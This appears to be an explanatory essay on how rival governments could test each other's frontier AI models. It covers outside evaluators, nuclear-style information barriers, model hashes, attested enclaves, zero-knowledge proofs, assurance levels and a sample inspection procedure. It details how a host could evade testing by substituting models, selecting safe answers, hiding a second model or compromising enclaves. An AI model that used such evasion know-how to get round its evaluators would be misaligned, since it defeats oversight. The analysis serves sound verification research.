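In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as the first of three steps towards controlling the pace of AI development. Anthropic committed to taking this step without waiting for others. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

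An evaluator who works inside a company might see its training records, talk to its staff and notice when the company replaces one model version with another. This would address the gap that METR identified after testing Sol. METR has published its own proposal for examining internal incidents, the controls on AI agents inside a company and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It also lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026.

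The value of an embedded evaluator depends on details such as who chooses her, which rooms and records are closed to her, and whether the company can edit what she publishes. Two American companies have pledged to admit outside evaluators, but that does not show that the Chinese government would believe them. An embedded evaluator would also learn more secrets than someone who tests a model through an endpoint, so companies have a strong reason to choose someone from their own side.

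A White House accord signed on 29 September is an even weaker basis for testing by a rival. President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described the arrangement as voluntary. An auditor need not attack a company's model to confirm that the company follows its own safety procedures, so a company could pass the audit despite a failure that those procedures missed.

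### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When American and Chinese officials began talks on the dangers of AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns as largely theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that China naturally regards American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. China would presumably view a request to attack its best models with the same suspicion.

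The two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They resumed discussions in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both with its ability to break into computer systems. After a summit in late September, they agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents.

The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to deal with incident reports rather than broad rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. Even then, a rival would learn only about failures that had already happened and that the host had chosen to disclose. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the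 most that US-China relations allowed.

Testing has since come up, but only in general terms. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, reported that in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging methods would not in itself give either country access to the other's models. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced any plan to test the other's models or to discuss doing so.

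Exchanging methods could still help. If both governments agreed on what counts as a dangerous answer, they would have less room to argue about a transcript later. But a host that knows how its rival tests models can prepare its own model to pass. The two governments could share their standards for judging answers and keep the questions secret.

Some testing of a rival state's models already happens without an agreement. METR lists three evaluations in 2025 of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all done without the companies' involvement. Both developers publish the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can run them without a host's filter, rate limit or curated endpoint. But METR received no assurances about how the companies had trained these models, and testing a published model cannot show whether its developer keeps a more capable one private.

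## Tools that hide secrets while proving something to the tester

A rival testing a secret model has no published weights to compare it with, so the rival has to take the host's word for which model is answering. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads, so engineers have built devices that check one fact about a secret object and reveal nothing else. Several tools for AI testing work in much the same way. They can show which model answered, but the host still has to agree to switch off its filters and allow enough queries.

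### A sealed detector with two lights

The device that showed only a green or red light in the 2009 Norwegian exercise is called an information barrier. A detector records the energies of gamma rays from a closed container, and software checks whether they match the declared material. A red light means the material is absent or there is too little of it. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, the device then deletes all its data.

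That version recognised only cobalt. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a later one that measures the ratio of two forms of plutonium. It shows only whether the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold, since the exact ratio in a warhead may be secret. The two countries tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and then modified it to make it more accurate.

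An information barrier has to satisfy both the host, who worries that the device secretly records more than it shows, and the inspectors, who worry that the host has rigged it to show green whatever is in the container. Each side would like to be the last to handle it before the measurement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* therefore requires both sides to approve the equipment and agree that it can't collect sensitive information. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo write in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that nuclear-armed states have tended to insist on making such equipment themselves, which gives everyone else a reason to distrust it.

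Norway and Britain designed their device together from ordinary electronic parts. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to swap any module and then take the removed one apart. Suppose the host brings ten copies of the module that processes the data, and the inspectors pick one to use and dismantle the other nine. If the host has rigged one copy, that copy escapes dismantling only if the inspectors happen to pick it for use, a 10% chance. If the host has rigged more than one, the inspectors will dismantle at least one of them, though they still have to recognise the tampering.

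In *The Disarmament Laboratory*, Plant (2019) considers trust in the equipment a harder problem than detecting the plutonium. The project ended in 2016, when the researchers published the full design and described it as a research tool that was not ready for use. Inspectors under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, used much cruder radiation detectors, and only to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

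A host can also cheat without tampering with the detector. It could remove some of the plutonium from a warhead before the inspection, or present a fake that gives off the right radiation. In a 2010 exercise in Britain, the hosts withheld details of the container and the building, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge how easily someone might fool the detector. An American field test in the 1960s had indicated that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about a weapon's design to be confident that it was real.

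### Committing to a model

The simplest tool for AI testing is a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 64 characters. It prevents the host from changing the model unnoticed once the test has begun. If the host changes even one of the model's billions of weights, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. By publishing the string before the test, the host commits itself to one version of the model without revealing the weights.

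The commitment should also cover the system prompt, the filters and the settings. It works like the glitter seals in the Norwegian exercise and has the same weakness. It ties the host to a particular file but doesn't show that the host uses that file for anything, or that the endpoint is running it. Testers can't calculate the hash themselves without the weights, so they need something they trust to calculate it.

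### A locked computer inside the host's computer

An enclave is a protected part of a computer with encrypted memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter what happens inside. The chip uses a secret key to sign an attestation, a statement identifying the software inside. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which an enclave runs safety tests for two parties who don't trust each other.

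The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then the developer uses the key to send in the model and the auditor uses it to send in the tests. The developer never sees the tests, and the auditor never sees the model's weights. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single score, with a signed statement linking it to the hashes of the model and the tests. The statement goes into a public log.

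Users can later talk to the model through another enclave, which runs only a model whose hash matches the log and signs each answer together with the prompt. If an answer is dangerous, the host can't plausibly claim that the testers invented the transcript or that a different model wrote it. Rival testers also can't keep a failure secret if the enclave has already published the bad score.

The prototype ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's enclaves, which used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that normally run AI models. As a result, it wrote only 1.84 tokens (short words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. Over the 84 hours of a challenge inspection, one such machine could write about 1,850 answers of 300 tokens each. If none of them showed a failure, the testers could rule out failure rates above about 0.16%.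 The enclave thus imposes a rate limit of its own unless the host provides more machines.

Schnabl and colleagues say that running a model in their system costs 21.7 times as much as running it on a graphics chip, but the ratio appears to be about 48 based on their own prices. They list $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics chip. The figure of 21.7 matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave, which costs about half as much as one with an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version using graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cost as little as five times the normal price. But they wrote in 2025 that such an enclave could not span several graphics chips, which rules out models too large for one chip.

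The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9% for the full model, although the two gave toxic answers at similar rates. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that both fail on the same questions. A rival should insist on testing the full model, since compression might remove a rare ability the rival is looking for.

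Enclaves have security flaws too. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that study patterns in the encrypted memory, interrupt the processor at chosen moments or trick it into treating two memory addresses as one. The system defends against these by letting users reject enclaves with known flaws. A state that owns the building and has a secret attack would still have an advantage.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

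A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

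In an AI test, the host could prove that a particular answer to a particular question came from the model it has committed to, while keeping the weights secret. Testers could check the proof on their own computers and would not have to trust any chip manufacturer.

The obstacle to such proofs is the amount of computing they need. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. If that meant 100 times slower than their prototype, one machine would produce about 18 proven answers in 84 hours. Even if none of the 18 showed a failure, the testers could rule out only failure rates above about 15%. The host could instead answer every question at normal speed, record the answers and later prove only those the testers choose. The testers would do best to choose refusals to answer their most dangerous questions, because a cheating host would most want to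 fake those.

Proofs and attestations do not automatically stop a host from choosing among genuine answers. A model uses random numbers to vary its wording, so a host that controls them can run the same question repeatedly and hand over the safest answer. If the model gives a dangerous answer half the time, ten attempts will produce at least one safe answer 99.9% of the time. To prevent this, the host and the testers can each supply part of the random numbers, with the host committing to its part before it sees theirs.

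| Tool | Restriction it repairs | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Changing the model during or after the test | Commit to the wrong model |
| Attested enclave | Substituting the model or altering its answers | Limit queries, or run a declared filter |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without a trusted chip | Limit queries, or use another model elsewhere |

With attestation, the testers know whether the attested software was running a filter, though not what the filter removed. An altered answer would no longer match its signature. The host could still withhold an answer, but the testers would notice it was missing.

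### Fixed tests and improvised attacks

These tools suit a fixed set of questions much better than red-teaming. Only a score has to leave the enclave, and a score out of 500 carries less than nine bits of information, far too little to smuggle out a model. The host never sees the questions, so it can't prepare for them or correct the answers.

Red-teamers have to see the model's actual answers. An enclave can encrypt the conversation so that the host sees neither the questions nor the answers, but then the host can't tell what its rival is learning. The information barrier avoids this problem by reducing the answer to a coloured light, but a red-teamer improvising an attack needs more information than that.

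An AI program could improvise inside the enclave, reading the answers, varying its questions and reporting only how many attacks succeeded. The experiments with hidden behaviours used an AI tester in a similar way, though not in an enclave. The enclave test would find only the attacks that the program was skilled enough to carry out, and both sides would have to agree on how it recognised a dangerous answer.

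### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. The paper's cost estimates are very rough, and its dates for the top two levels assume large investments.

| Level | Main access and checks | What it can miss | Expected readiness | Estimated cost |
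|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Endpoint access to several versions, with filters on or off | Any deliberate concealment | January 2026 | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some internal access, staff interviews, statistical checks that the tested and deployed models match | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring or the chips | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
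| AAL-4 | Attested hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The ability to switch off filters appears at the lowest level because it needs only the developer's permission. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly this access. Brundage and colleagues also include generous rate limits in the minimum. Developers could therefore lift two of the three main restrictions without new technology.

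Removing doubt about which model is answering takes much more work. The statistical checks at AAL-2 would expose many substitutions, but earlier studies found that closely related models can pass them. Auditors at that level also assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, and a rival government fits that description.

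They intend AAL-4 for such cases and suggest that it could be used to verify cooperation between the United States and China. They call its findings "treaty-grade", but in January 2026 they considered the level infeasible. It would let auditors inspect weights and training data, interview staff and arrive at short notice, which goes well beyond managed access. Few states would offer that to a rival. Enclaves are appealing because they might give testers some of the same confidence while keeping the weights secret.

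### An inspection with these tools

In the following illustrative procedure, each step adapts a rule for chemical inspections. No state has agreed to the procedure, and nobody has shown that the hardware would withstand an attack by a determined government.

The two states would settle the details long before either suspected the other. Norway and the United Kingdom found that improvised visits were unlikely to be very useful, because a cautious host with no agreed procedure to follow will impose severe restrictions. The chemical treaty's Confidentiality Annex provides for similar agreements on individual facilities.

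With a **committed snapshot**, the host publishes a hash of the weights, system prompt and filters whenever it deploys a new version of its model. When its rival requests an inspection, the host must supply the version already on record and can't prepare a safer one. The treaty's closest equivalent is the log of vehicles leaving a suspected site.

The testers pick production servers at random, much as paragraph 48(f) lets inspectors choose buildings, and check the snapshot against those servers' attestations. Suppose the host has 1,000 servers and runs a different model on 50 of them. If the testers check 60 servers, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the host runs the other model on a single server, their chance of finding it is 6%.

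**Filters off at a secure site.** The testers attack the snapshot inside a sealed data centre guarded by both states and disconnected from the internet. The host switches off its filters, following paragraph 41's requirement to give the greatest degree of access. The testers then repeat their successful attacks with the filters on to measure what share of the model failures they found is hidden by the filters. As in the Norwegian exercise, the testers leave their phones outside and hand over their notes for review.

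**An agreed number of queries.** The testers can send 84,000 queries during the treaty's 84 hours, at any pace and without having their conversations interrupted. That is enough for the bound of 0.0036% in the earlier example. At the prototype's prices, 84,000 answers of 300 tokens would cost about $1,460 and keep 46 machines busy. A larger model would cost more, but a host would struggle to justify a strict limit because of the expense.

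**A sealed copy.** An encrypted copy of the snapshot stays at the site, and each state holds half of the key. It serves the same purpose as the reserve portions of a chemical sample. If the two sides disagree about a result, they can open the copy together and repeat the attack. They would need to control the model's random numbers to get the same answer, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to do this.

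The system numbers each query and records whether the model answered, the model refused or the host blocked it. For each blocked query, the host has to offer other evidence, as in paragraph 42. The final report lists these cases, as in paragraph 59.

How much the random check would strengthen a null result depends on how many servers the host needs for an unsafe model. In the earlier example, a host with an unsafe model had a 20% chance of supplying a substitute, so a clean run could favour "safe" by a factor of at most 5. If such a host had to keep the unsafe model on 50 of its 1,000 servers, the random check would raise that limit to about 120. If it needed only one server, the limit would rise to just 5.3.

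### Chips, leaks and second models

The first objection is that anyone who can forge the chip manufacturer's signature can fake an attestation, and the prototype relies on Amazon, an American company. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers and letting each party decide which one to believe. They recognise that this makes secrecy worse, because a single compromised enclave could leak the model. If three enclaves each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised, leaving no reliable result, is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one could leak the model is about 27%.

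*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests putting some of the checks outside the chips. Devices that both states have examined could copy the data passing between chips or measure their power use, for comparison with what the host says it is running. According to the paper, a determined state would probably be able to get around both these devices and the chips' own security until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure processors and tamper-proof cases to existing chips would take one to three years, and that replacing the chips with more secure ones would take two to five. A single test site would need far fewer chips than a system for monitoring a whole country, so states could start there.

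A host may also worry about leaks through the answers. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users can extract information about a model by prompting it, and their system doesn't prevent this. Limiting queries helps. Even if every token carried part of the weights, 84,000 answers of 300 tokens could hold only about 1% of the prototype's compressed model. A more realistic danger is that testers could use the answers to imitate the model. Keeping the transcripts at the secure site would reduce that risk, though the testers would still remember what worked.

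The hardest objection to answer is that a host can submit one model for testing and use another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes accounting for all the computing in known data centres and searching for hidden ones, supported by intelligence work, staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers. But the paper considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Its measures might expose the training of a second model, but once that model is trained, a small military unit could run it on far fewer chips. The testers might then have to rely on someone inside the unit to tell them about it.
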